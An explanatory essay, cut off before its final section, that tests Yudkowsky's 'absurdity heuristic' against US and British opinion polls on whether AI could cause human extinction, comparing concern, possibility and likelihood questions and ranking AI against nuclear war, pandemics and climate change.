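# Do polls on AI extinction risk refute the prediction that unprecedented catastrophes are dismissed as absurd?

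## What does the absurdity heuristic predict about an unprecedented catastrophe?

AI extinction risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence kills all humans. For decades it was discussed mostly by a small circle of researchers and philosophers. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a sentence (the CAIS statement) calling it a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement, as did hundreds of scientists. In polls since 2023, large shares of the public, sometimes majorities, have said that AI could end the human race.

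Those answers are hard to reconcile with the theory that people rely on an absurdity heuristic, a mental shortcut that treats anything very unlike past experience as impossible or not worth considering. No event has ever killed all humans, let alone one that began with a computer program, so AI extinction risk is about as unlike past experience as a hazard can be. If people judge such risks by this shortcut, most of them should dismiss this one. Whether the polls refute the theory depends on what it predicts, and its original statement leaves much of that unclear.

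### How the heuristic works and when it fails

That statement is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007), a short blog essay. Yudkowsky writes about human reasoning and AI, and in 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The essay is tentative and reports no experiment. Yudkowsky suggests that if there is an absurdity heuristic, it looks like the mirror image of a better-known shortcut, the representativeness heuristic.

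Representativeness means judging how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a bright philosophy graduate who had marched against nuclear weapons, to 88 students, and 89 percent ranked "bank teller and active feminist" as more probable than "bank teller". This is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but the longer description resembles Linda more. The absurdity heuristic applies the same rule to poor resemblance, so an outcome seems less probable the less it looks like what a process normally produces. Yudkowsky's examples are an egg unscrambling itself, water flowing upward, dead people coming back to life and machines thinking.

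Yudkowsky also suspects that people are quicker to call a claim absurd when it asks something of them. If someone reports seeing a little blue man in the street, people just find it odd, but they resist more strongly if he says the little blue man will bring them a pot of gold in exchange for their wallet. Such resistance is usually correct, which is why the heuristic exists.

Absurdity bias is the error people make when the absurdity heuristic rejects something that is possible or likely, such as a helium balloon rising. Yudkowsky's essay gives three circumstances that produce it. The first is when people know an underlying law. Anyone who can calculate that a balloon will rise should trust the calculation, however odd the result seems. (In 1913 the radio pioneer Lee de Forest faced a fraud charge for telling investors that the human voice would soon cross the Atlantic.) The second is more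 general and occurs when people let a surface rule override abstract evidence, as when a reader rejects studies finding no net health benefit from extra medical spending because medicine cures people. The third is when the surface rules themselves change. Yudkowsky puts the future in this class because, over fifty years, it usually breaks the rules of thumb of the people who tried to predict it.

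The essay's boldest conclusion from this is that over the last few centuries the heuristic "has done worse than maximum entropy". Maximum entropy here means spreading belief evenly over the outcomes, which amounts to saying "I don't know". Readers objected in the comments. One pointed out that the absurd things that came true are a selected sample, and recalled a list of forecasts from 1900 that had been about half right. Another defended the essay by arguing that if "absurd" means a 1 percent chance, but one in ten of the things people call absurd actually happens, the one miss reduces accuracy more than the nine hits increase it.

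The calculation is correct, but it does not establish Yudkowsky's claim. A standard way to score a forecaster is to multiply together the probabilities they gave to whatever actually occurred. If one of ten such events occurs, a person who gave each event a 1 percent chance scores about 0.009, one who correctly said 10 percent scores about 0.039, and one who said 50 percent, the "I don't know" answer, scores about 0.001. Dismissing the events as absurd and giving them 1 percent is therefore a poor forecast, but still better than "I don't know". It becomes worse than "I don't know" only when the probability given falls below about one in a thousand. The heuristic does the most harm when people give strange events no chance at all, so a test of it has to distinguish "very unlikely" from "impossible".

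The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander partly defends the absurdity heuristic in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*. He was responding to a reader's concern about an earlier post, which had mocked a planned Saudi skyscraper as long as Ireland mainly for being absurd. Alexander replies that every argument eventually rests on a premise its author thinks it would be absurd to doubt, and that the useful skill is knowing when to dig further. One of his tests is to ask why a claim has come up at all. A random number needs no refuting, but a claim from a government or the heads of the largest AI companies needs at least an explanation of why they would make it. By that test, poll respondents who had heard the warnings of 2023 had some reason not to call the risk absurd, whatever their views about AI.

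### Availability and normalcy

Two related ideas are often used in place of the absurdity heuristic, and they predict different things. One is the availability heuristic, which is judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. People think homicide is more common than suicide because murders make the news, but suicide was about twice as common in the United States when researchers tested this in 1978. Yudkowsky's *Availability* (2007) reports a follow-up in which errors of this kind correlated at 0.85 and 0.89 with the space that two newspapers gave to each cause of death.

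Normalcy bias is the tendency to assume that things will go on as they have, even when there are warnings. For example, an office worker might hear the fire alarm and finish typing an email. The worker still expects an ordinary afternoon, despite knowing that a fire is possible and being able to picture one easily.

Yudkowsky treats availability as one source of absurdity bias. Nobody can recall an event that has never happened, so people give it a probability of zero. His evidence is that householders turn down flood insurance even at heavily subsidised prices, and that the worst flood in living memory seems to set the upper limit of what they prepare for. He calls them "very much prisoners of their experience", a phrase taken in this essay from the economist Howard Kunreuther and colleagues and credited elsewhere by Yudkowsky to a 1962 study by the geographer Robert Kates. Dams and levees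 can raise the average yearly damage, because they stop the small floods and people then build on the plain, where the rare large flood does much more damage.

A record flood is a larger version of something everyone on the flood plain has seen. Availability and normalcy bias both predict that people will neglect it, but the absurdity heuristic gives them little reason to, because the flood is not strange. A machine uprising has never happened and resembles nothing in history, so the absurdity heuristic predicts that people will dismiss it. Availability predicts that they will overrate the risk, because anyone who has seen *The Terminator* can easily recall an example. Yudkowsky (2006), in the book chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, remarks that reporters writing about AI cite the film as though it were a historical case, and calls this mistake generalisation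 from fictional evidence. Normalcy bias makes no clear prediction about what people will say of such a risk, but it does predict that they will carry on as before.

### What earlier writers expected of the public

In the chapter, Yudkowsky came closer to forecasting public opinion than anywhere else in his early work. He wrote that people may tend to underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced an extinction event. He also made an observation that has little to do with probability. He thought that catastrophes much larger than any on record push people into a "separate magisterium", a frame of mind that belongs to myth and film, in which someone who would never hurt a child says that perhaps the species does not deserve to survive. He called this observation an anecdote and added that there was not yet any experimental literature on the psychology of extinction.

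Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and legal scholar, made the case for a wider public in the book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He told a Washington seminar that such hazards are "too weird for most people to take seriously", according to *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005), a report by the think tank Resources for the Future. He called the obstacle "imagination cost" and said that only the sight of a disaster, such as the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, could overcome it. A year after the tsunami, he wrote in *Coping with Catastrophic Risks*, a column for Project Syndicate, that people tend to dismiss low probabilities and so give politicians little support for precautions. He also cited politicians' short terms and small countries' tendency to wait for large ones to pay, neither of which requires an error about probability.

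Weirdness may not be why people dismiss these catastrophes. In *Thinking about the indeterminate* (2005), a review of Posner's book, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff pointed out that disaster films had already given the public vivid pictures of many of these events, but people had no record from which to judge the odds. Fischhoff was also uneasy about Posner's use of psychology, which often did not match Fischhoff's own reading of the research and seemed to give equal weight to good and bad sources.

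The law professor Jonathan Wiener (2005) raised a more damaging point in *Book Reviews*. Research by Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and others had found that people sometimes neglect routine risks and overstate rare ones that they dread. If that finding carries over to extinction, psychologists should have predicted a frightened public. Wiener nonetheless came to share Posner's worry, and called the neglect of rare global disasters the "tragedy of the uncommons". In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, the abstract of a talk at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, he attributes this neglect to an "unavailability heuristic" and a numbness to mass death, and expects experts to worry more than the public about such risks. According to Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019), the journalist Bryan Walsh similarly argued that people judge danger by emotional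 memory and have no such memory of extinction.

Very little of this was about AI. Posner's book focused on asteroids, abrupt climate change, engineered pathogens and accidents in particle accelerators. In *Catastrophe*, the blogger Peter (2005) admired the book but was disappointed by how little it said about AI. The people who expected the public to laugh at AI risk were mostly those trying to explain it. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, wrote in *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023) that it had spent ten years worrying about "sounding like 'sci fi'", until a YouGov poll in April 2023 found 46 percent of Americans concerned. MIRI (2024) also found the public and policymakers "more receptive" to its arguments than it had expected. Whatever the 2007 essay strictly implies, their surprise is informative, because both organisations had thought about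 the matter for years and MIRI is Yudkowsky's own.

Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that AI would have no "fire alarm", meaning an event that makes it socially acceptable to react. In *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a forum discussion from 2023, one commenter concluded that there had been an alarm and Yudkowsky was wrong. Someone replied that concern might fade after a year and that people might then dismiss the danger as a stale problem from 2023.

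### Three predictions that a survey could contradict

Predictions this loose are compatible with almost any poll result. Indifference can be attributed to the absurdity heuristic, and alarm to dread or the influence of films. Yudkowsky's chapter warns against arguing this way, since any uncomfortable idea can be made to fit some psychological error. The prediction therefore needs to be specified before looking at the polls, and it can take three forms, from strongest to weakest.

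Read plainly, the absurdity heuristic predicts that people will call an unprecedented catastrophe impossible or give it almost no probability. This prediction fails if most people say that AI could cause human extinction, and if few put the chance at or near zero when asked for a number. It still fails if a minority dismiss the risk or a large group call it "unlikely", because people who call something unlikely have still considered it.

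A weaker prediction than dismissal is discounting, where people accept that an unprecedented catastrophe could happen but rate it below hazards that have precedents. A poll would count against this prediction if respondents rated AI level with or above nuclear war and pandemics on the same question. A low rank for AI is harder to interpret, because a well-informed person might put AI below nuclear war for good reasons. The comparison is also imperfect because, although atomic bombs have burned cities and plagues have emptied towns, neither has come close to killing everyone. Extinction by any route is therefore unprecedented, and the hazards differ only in how familiar their beginnings are.

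The inaction prediction is that people will say the catastrophe is possible but give it no priority and do nothing about it. A survey would contradict this if it found that people rank AI extinction risk among the problems that matter most to them, or that they vote, give money or campaign because of it. Of the three predictions, this one is the most likely to come true, but it would be the weakest evidence that people find the catastrophe absurd, because inaction has other causes. The nuclear threat has a precedent in Hiroshima, yet FrameWorks Institute's *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (2016) found nuclear weapons "exceptionally low on the public's list of concerns" in the United States. People also hold back because others do. In an experiment that Yudkowsky's chapter describes, 75 percent of subjects sitting alone reported smoke coming under a door, compared with 10 percent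 of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

### What pollsters ask

The form of a poll's questions determines which prediction the poll can test. Five forms are common, and they are easy to confuse in a headline. The likelihood wording below comes from Verasight's *Nuclear war within three years seems unlikely to half of Americans* (2024), which offered four grades from "very unlikely" to "very likely" and a "don't know" option that 19 percent of respondents chose. The open wording follows a summer 2024 survey of 1,452 British adults by the research group Rethink Priorities. The other three are generic examples of types that pollsters word in many ways.

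| Kind of question | Sample wording | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | How worried are you that AI will cause human extinction? | Outright dismissal, loosely |
| Possibility | Could AI cause human extinction? | Outright dismissal |
| Likelihood | "In your opinion, how likely is a nuclear war in the next 3 years?" (Verasight) | Outright dismissal; discounting, if the poll asks it of several hazards |
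| Choice | Which of these are most likely to cause human extinction? Pick up to three. | Discounting |
| Open | Name three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years" (Rethink Priorities) | Discounting, and whether people think of AI at all |

A question about concern is an imprecise test because worry depends on both probability and stakes. Someone who gives extinction one chance in a thousand may reasonably be very worried about it, and someone who thinks it likely may have stopped worrying. None of the five, as worded here, tests inaction, which would require an open-ended question about the country's most important problems or evidence of what people do.

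Every form except the open question has the weakness of naming the risk. The absurdity heuristic is partly a theory about which ideas people never consider, and a pollster who reads out "artificial intelligence causing human extinction" has already introduced the idea to the respondent. The question also signals that a serious organisation thinks the subject is worth asking about, which makes a strange answer less embarrassing. A "yes, it could" under those conditions is evidence against the claim that people find the idea impossible, but much weaker evidence that they had ever thought of it before being asked.

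In the British survey, about 9 percent of adults named AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction, whereas about 17 percent had picked it from YouGov's list the year before. Nearly everyone in the open survey gave three answers, while YouGov's respondents seem to have averaged about two. That difference should have raised the unprompted figures, and climate change did rise, from 38 percent on the list to 58 percent unprompted. Nuclear war also fell, however, from 55 to 42 percent, perhaps because many respondents wrote only "war". Rethink Priorities guesses that AI's figure was lower either because the idea does not occur to people until someone suggests it, though they then find it plausible, or because it does occur to them and they leave it out for fear of looking silly. Either would be a trace of the absurdity heuristic in people who would have picked AI from a list.

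## How many people say that AI could end humanity?

Pollsters have asked Americans about AI extinction risk many times since the spring of 2023. Depending on the question, between about a quarter and three quarters of respondents have given the more worried answer. Most of that spread comes from wording. Opinion has changed less, and comparing one pollster's results on the same question over time shows how much.

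### Concern

The polling firm YouGov began a series of US polls on 3 April 2023 with *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a question that ends "will cause the end of the human race on Earth?" Of 20,810 adults, 19 percent were very concerned, 27 percent somewhat concerned, 23 percent not very concerned and 17 percent not at all concerned, while 13 percent were not sure. The often-quoted 46 percent combines the very and somewhat concerned.

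People on social media and in the press criticised the questions YouGov had asked just before the one about extinction. Respondents had said whether they expected AI to overtake human intelligence and whether they supported a pause in AI development, and the pause question mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". A week later, YouGov ran a new poll of 1,000 adult citizens. It first asked about the end of humanity from any cause, listed AI with eight other possible causes, and moved the pause question later. It also asked how likely each cause was before asking about concern, and the 10 percent who called extinction by AI impossible skipped the concern question. The concerned share was again 46 percent, with 18 percent very concerned and 28 percent somewhat concerned.

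That agreement is reassuring, but YouGov changed several things at once. Removing the mention of profound risks probably lowered concern, and opening with the end of the human race may have raised it, so the two effects could have cancelled each other out.

80,000 Hours, the careers charity, called the 46 percent "surprisingly high". It added the caution "if we take the results at face value", and concluded that AI extinction risk was "quickly becoming a common concern". The concern was certainly common, but over the next year and a half it became less so. YouGov repeated the question on 20 November 2023, six months after the CAIS statement, and 43 percent of 1,989 adults were concerned. The share who were not at all concerned had gone up from 17 to 23 percent. A year later the concerned share was down to 36 percent, in a YouGov survey of 1,110 adults described by Nanji, in *How Concerned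 Are Americans About AI?*

The share who were concerned then recovered to 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent in June (YouGov, 2025). When YouGov (2026) put the question to 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April 2026, 45 percent were concerned (18 percent very and 27 percent somewhat).

Polls of about 1,100 people have a margin of error of roughly 4 points, so a difference between two of them is hard to explain by chance once it reaches five or six points. The drop from 46 to 36 percent and the climb back to 45 are both well beyond that. The slip from 46 to 43 percent during 2023 is borderline even with larger samples, and the rise from 43 to 45 percent could easily be noise. Americans were therefore about as concerned in April 2026 as they had been three years earlier, with a real dip in between. The forum commenter who guessed in 2023 that concern might fade after a year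 was right that it would fade, but it later recovered.

Concern seemed to have risen further by September 2026, at least among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that 61 percent of liberals were concerned, up from 42 percent in 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Unless moderates had become much less concerned, the national total was above its 2023 level.

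Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reported a far higher number, with 73 percent of American adults concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Of all respondents, 38 percent were very concerned, 35 percent somewhat concerned, 14 percent not so concerned and 11 percent not concerned at all. Quinnipiac's wording makes a weaker claim than YouGov's, because something can threaten human survival without ending it, as many people would say the nuclear stand-off over Cuba did in 1962. A respondent who expects humanity to come through a dangerous period can be very concerned on Quinnipiac's wording and much less so on YouGov's.

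Some of the 73 percent may also have been thinking of people deliberately misusing AI. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting by themselves.

In YouGov's April 2026 survey, concern about AI varied with the outcome people were asked about. Between 65 and 81 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about each of 15 other possible results of AI, including deepfakes, lost privacy, job losses and harmful weapons, compared with 45 percent for the end of the human race. Quinnipiac's 73 percent falls within the range for those more ordinary harms.

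CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) can be confused with these polls because of its title. Most Americans in the CBS poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This worry is not evidence about extinction either way, because an AI that drains a pension fund or shuts down a hospital also harms people.

### Possibility

In August 2023, the AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours tighter regulation of AI, published the best-known poll result on whether people think AI could end humanity. YouGov surveyed registered voters for the institute, and 76 percent agreed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Democrats and Republicans barely differed, at 75 and 78 percent, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's news item on the survey.

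To agree with this, a voter only has to accept that AI could, at some unspecified time, become a threat. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten thousand could consistently agree. In the same survey, 86 percent thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, which could be of any size. That is about ten points more than the share who thought AI could become a threat to everybody.

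The 76 percent figure therefore overstates how many voters believe that AI poses an extinction risk. It is more useful for testing how many dismiss the idea outright, because a person who finds it absurd should disagree even that it "could" happen. The 24 percent who did not agree include undecided voters as well as those who rejected the idea. YouGov's April 2023 poll also suggests that outright dismissal is uncommon, since only 10 percent chose "impossible" when given that option. The regulation group had an interest in a high number, but YouGov had no such interest in its earlier poll.

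### Likelihood

Respondents have to make a harder judgment when asked how likely extinction is than when asked whether it could happen. In the April 2023 poll that offered "impossible" as an answer, 44 percent of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end the human race, almost the same as the share who were concerned about it.

Yahoo and YouGov interviewed 1,770 adults between October 23 and 27, 2025, and 53 percent called it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity", according to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* (2025). The word "will" seems to be a much stronger commitment than the regulation group's "could".

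The other answers in that poll make it harder to know how firmly respondents held this view. They also judged several rival forecasts, and majorities found nearly all of them likely. Sixty-one percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63 percent that it would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. These shares add up to 124 percent, so if everyone answered both items, at least 24 percent called both outcomes likely. Such answers can be consistent, because a person torn between two futures might call each "somewhat likely" and mean about even odds. On that reading, the 53 percent includes many people who think AI is about as likely to destroy humanity as not, and a headline about what "most Americans think AI will do" overstates their view.

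Neither likelihood question gave a deadline, which can greatly affect the answers. When YouGov asked in April 2023 about the end of humanity from any cause, 18 percent thought it at least somewhat likely within ten years and 51 percent within a thousand. A respondent who says AI will probably destroy humanity may mean within their grandchildren's lifetimes or many centuries from now.

### One September poll under several headlines

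In mid-September 2026, several news outlets reported that most Americans saw a risk of AI destroying humanity, but their figures differed slightly. Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) on September 16. The same day, a wire story in The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), put the share at "about two-thirds" and attributed the poll to *Politico*. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), published two days later, also gave the share as two-thirds.

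These are almost certainly all the same survey. The London firm Public First carried it out online for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September, with 2,064 adults and a margin of error of 2.2 points. Of the respondents, 17 percent called the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity "almost certain", 20 percent called it "significant" and 26 percent moderate, for a total of exactly 63 percent. Another 22 percent thought the risk was very small or non-existent, and the remaining 15 percent were probably undecided.

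The majority depends on counting "moderate" answers. Without them, 37 percent saw a significant risk or near-certainty. The respondents also graded a risk rather than saying they were afraid, and a person can calmly call a risk moderate. The lowest grade is hard to interpret too, since it combines people who see no risk with people who see a very small one, and only the first group fits outright dismissal.

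The timing may have helped raise the figures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just called on American AI companies to slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had backed the call. About half of the respondents believed that AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean it, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. Scott Alexander advised asking why a strange claim has come up at all. Most respondents had an answer, and those who thought the warnings were marketing could use theirs to dismiss the claim.

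### Outside the United States

There is little evidence from other countries, and most of it comes from Britain. The main sources are YouGov's 2023 list question and Rethink Priorities' 2024 open survey. Rethink Priorities concluded that AI risk was not a wholly niche worry in Britain, but that the public was much less concerned about it than about nuclear weapons or climate change.

The lower British figures, 17 percent from the list and 9 percent unprompted, don't show that the British are calmer than the Americans, at 46 or 73 percent. British respondents had to choose a few causes above all others, while Americans could be concerned about as many as they liked. Someone very worried about AI but slightly more worried about war, climate change and disease would count as concerned in the American polls but be missing from the British totals.

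On 10 September 2026 YouGov asked people in Britain a more comparable question, whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". But "realistic" is stronger than "possible" and weaker than "likely", and none of the American polls used the word. To compare countries, pollsters need to ask the same question, in translation, in several of them at about the same time. Until they do this for extinction, claims about what people think of AI extinction risk will apply mostly to Americans.

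### Wording or change over time?

| Kind of question | Pollster and date | Sample | What respondents judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | YouGov, 3 April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% concerned (19 very, 27 somewhat); 23 not very, 17 not at all, 13 not sure |
| Concern | YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 US citizens | Same outcome, after an "impossible" option | 46% concerned (18 very, 28 somewhat) |
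| Concern | YouGov, 20 November 2023 | 1,989 US adults | Same | 43% concerned (18 very, 25 somewhat); 24 not very, 23 not at all, 11 not sure |
| Concern | YouGov, 27 November–3 December 2024, in Nanji | 1,110 US adults | Same | 36% concerned |
| Concern | YouGov, March 2025 | US adults | Same | 37% concerned |
| Concern | YouGov, 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 US citizens | Same | 43% concerned (16 very, 27 somewhat) |
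| Concern | YouGov, 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 US citizens | Same | 45% concerned (18 very, 27 somewhat); 22 not very, 16 not at all, 18 not sure |
| Concern | Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September 2026 (release) | US adults | Future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% concerned (38 very, 35 somewhat); 14 not so, 11 not at all |
| Possibility | AI Policy Institute and YouGov, August 2023 (release) | US registered voters | AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | 76% agreed |
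| Likelihood | YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 US citizens | AI ending the human race | 44% at least somewhat likely; 10 impossible |
| Likelihood | Yahoo and YouGov, 23–27 October 2025, in Android Central | 1,770 US adults | "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Likelihood | *Politico* and Public First, 13–15 September 2026, in The Express Tribune and Landymore | 2,064 US adults | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20 significant, 26 moderate; 22 very small or none |
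| Choice | YouGov, 2023 | British adults | Most likely causes of extinction, from a list | 17% picked AI |
| Open | Rethink Priorities, summer 2024 | 1,452 British adults | Three most likely causes of extinction within 100 years | 9% named AI |

The table shouldn't be read as a single series showing large swings in American opinion, because the polls asked different questions. In 2023, YouGov found 46 percent, 76 percent and then 43 percent, and the 76 percent came from a different question than the other two. That gap of about 30 points is three times the widest swing in the repeated concern question over three years. Some of these polls sampled registered voters and others all adults, but that is unlikely to explain more than a little of the gap.

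The polls on how likely extinction is don't show a trend either, because the three polls used different questions. The share who considered it likely was 44 percent in April 2023 and 53 percent in October 2025. In the early summer of 2026, The Argument, an American magazine, found that only about a quarter of registered voters called extinction from AI likely. It is not credible that the belief halved in eight months while YouGov's concern figure stayed in the low-to-middle forties.

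The answer options also affect the results. YouGov lets respondents choose "not sure", and 18 percent did in April 2026. Quinnipiac's four published answers add up to 98 percent, so almost nobody was undecided. Excluding undecided respondents from both polls raises YouGov's figure from 45 percent to 54 and Quinnipiac's from 73 to 74, which narrows the gap from 28 points to 20.

The polls don't show how much of the remaining 20 points is a real rise in alarm between April and September 2026, because Quinnipiac has no earlier result for its survival question. Two results suggest that wording explains much of the gap. Even liberals, whose concern had grown so much, reached only 61 percent on YouGov's question in September, well short of Quinnipiac's figure for the whole country. Quinnipiac did repeat a question about whether AI will do more harm than good in daily life, and the share expecting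 more harm, 53 percent in September, had hardly changed since March. Fear of extinction could still have grown while views about daily life stayed the same.

Naming AI seems to add little to people's concern. In February 2026 YouGov asked 2,177 citizens about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41 percent were concerned, compared with 45 percent for AI a month later. AI is a technology, so anyone concerned about AI ending the human race should also be concerned about a technology doing so. Similarly, in the April 2023 poll, 43 percent were concerned about human extinction in general and 46 percent about extinction by AI. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific case more likely than a broader one that includes it, as Tversky and Kahneman's subjects did with Linda the bank teller. Gaps of three or four points are within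 the margin of error, but YouGov's explanation has stronger support in the 66 percent who were concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons, far more than were concerned about extinction in general.

The question's wording has stayed the same, but the questions around it have changed. In April 2026 it came last of the 30 that YouGov published, after a long series on AI's possible harms, its consciousness and its use in deadly force. Three years earlier it was the last of three. The trend is the best available, but the stated margin of error would not reflect a shift of a few points caused by the surrounding questions.

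### How many rule it out?

For the absurdity heuristic, the share of people who give the most dismissive answer matters more than the share who are worried. In April 2023, 10 percent of Americans called extinction by AI impossible. On YouGov's concern question, 17, 23 and 16 percent were "not at all concerned" in the three surveys with full published scales, and 11 percent gave the equivalent answer to Quinnipiac. In the *Politico* poll, 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. The share giving the most dismissive answer stays between about a tenth and a quarter, while the share of worried Americans varies by tens of points with the question.

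Some people who answered "not at all concerned" may still take the risk seriously. A woman of 80, for example, may think AI quite likely to end humanity in the twenty-third century but not worry about it. Others who find the idea ridiculous may have picked "not very concerned" because it sounded more polite. Even if everyone who was "not very concerned" in April 2026 is counted as dismissing the risk, the total is 38 percent, still short of the majority we would expect if the public dismissed it outright.

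Unsure answers are harder to interpret. The share of respondents who were unsure rose from 13 percent in YouGov's first poll to 18 percent in April 2026, after three years in which AI was constantly in the news. Some may have thought about the question and found it too hard, which would be reasonable, since specialists disagree about it, while others may never have thought about it before the poll.

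## How does AI compare with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change?

Few Americans rule out extinction by AI, but the public may still discount it relative to hazards that have precedents. In surveys that ask about several hazards in the same way, the public puts AI well below nuclear war and usually below pandemics and climate change. The size of the gap depends on whether respondents rate each hazard separately or have to pick a few.

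### Rating nine causes one at a time

YouGov's second April 2023 poll, which offered "impossible" as an answer, has the most detailed comparison. It asked about each of nine possible causes of extinction, chosen partly from replies to an earlier open question. YouGov's article gives likelihood figures for six of them. The figures for pandemics, climate change and asteroids come from 98 Rock's *1000 people were asked what will end humanity. Heres the breakdown* (2023), a radio station's item whose other figures match YouGov's.

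| Cause of extinction | Very or somewhat concerned | Very or somewhat likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | 70% |
| World war | 66% | 67% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 56% |
| Climate change | 52% | 53% |
| AI | 46% | 44% |
| Act of God | 42% | 62% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% | 50% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% | 36% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

AI ranked fifth for concern and seventh for likelihood. It trailed nuclear weapons by 20 points on concern and 26 on likelihood, pandemics by 7 and 12, and climate change by 6 and 9. The gaps with pandemics and climate change are modest, but they are probably a little too large to be sampling error.

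The gap between the two columns is widest for acts of God, which 62 percent thought likely but only 42 percent were concerned about. Some believers presumably look forward to the end, or at least don't dread it. In YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025), 9 percent of Americans said that thinking about the end of the world made them excited, and 52 percent said neither excited nor scared. Fewer people were also concerned about asteroids than thought them likely, perhaps because they imagine the impact as very far off. AI was the only cause that more people were concerned about than thought likely. The difference is just two points, but it is enough to put AI ahead of asteroids in concern and behind them in likelihood.

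A poll with a looser question found a similar order. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, commissioned it for *Existential threats*, and it surveyed 10,659 people in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia in August 2024. Of these, 76 percent considered climate change a significant threat, 71 percent said the same of pandemics and 60 percent of AI. A significant threat need not mean extinction, and many respondents may have been thinking of job losses, which worried 81 percent of them. The poll also found that 58 percent saw nuclear weapons as a source of insecurity, but this was a different question, so the result can't be ranked with the others.

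High ratings on a list of nine ways for humanity to end may overstate what people believe about any of them, because someone alarmed about climate change can only say so on such a list by calling extinction likely. In December 2025, YouGov asked about extinction alongside milder results of climate change, as reported in *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful*. Between 56 and 58 percent of respondents thought each of three milder results likely: the loss of cities to rising seas, the displacement of large numbers of people, and serious damage to the global economy. Only a quarter thought extinction likely, less than half the share in the 2023 poll. A similar share of registered voters, 27 percent, called extinction from AI likely in the poll described by Jain (2026) in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. Different pollsters asked different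 groups, so the similarity proves little, but it gives no sign that Americans think extinction by AI much less likely than extinction by climate change.

### Choosing or recalling a few

AI falls much further behind when respondents can choose only a few causes. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 American citizens in August 2025 to pick up to three causes of extinction from a list of eleven. Nuclear war came first with 55 percent, followed by climate change (34 percent), a pandemic (26 percent) and an asteroid (22 percent). "Robots / artificial intelligence" came fifth with 16 percent, one point ahead of volcanoes and tsunamis.

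When YouGov asked the same question six weeks later, in its September survey about the Rapture, 12 percent chose AI and 14 percent chose a religious apocalypse. AI's drop from 16 percent may be chance, since each poll had a margin of error of almost 4 points. Earlier questions about God and the Book of Revelation may also have steered a few people towards the religious answer.

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults to choose the single most likely cause of extinction. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) estimated from their answers that 42 percent thought it was nuclear war, 8 percent a pandemic and 4 percent AI. Climate change came second, and asteroids also ranked above AI, which came last of the five specific hazards.

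In the group's British survey of summer 2024, people wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, report that 58 percent named climate change, 42 percent nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 37 percent pandemics, and 25 percent asteroids and other cosmic events. Nine percent named AI, about the same share as named natural disasters such as earthquakes and storms. The nuclear figure leaves out people who wrote only "war". Combining every kind of war and weapon gives 75 percent, more than for climate change.

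| Kind of question | Survey | Nuclear war | Climate change | Pandemic | AI | AI as a share of the nuclear figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern, each cause rated | YouGov, US, April 2023 | 66% | 52% | 53% | 46% | 70% |
| Likelihood, each cause rated | YouGov, US, April 2023 | 70% | 53% | 56% | 44% | 63% |
| Choice, up to three | YouGov, US, August 2025 | 55% | 34% | 26% | 16% | 29% |
| Choice, up to three | YouGov, US, September 2025 | 51% | 35% | 26% | 12% | 24% |
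| Choice, one only | Elsey and Moss, US, April 2023 | 42% | second place | 8% | 4% | 10% |
| Open, three answers | Elsey and Moss, Britain, summer 2024 | 42% | 58% | 37% | 9% | 21% |

### Why AI falls behind when people must choose

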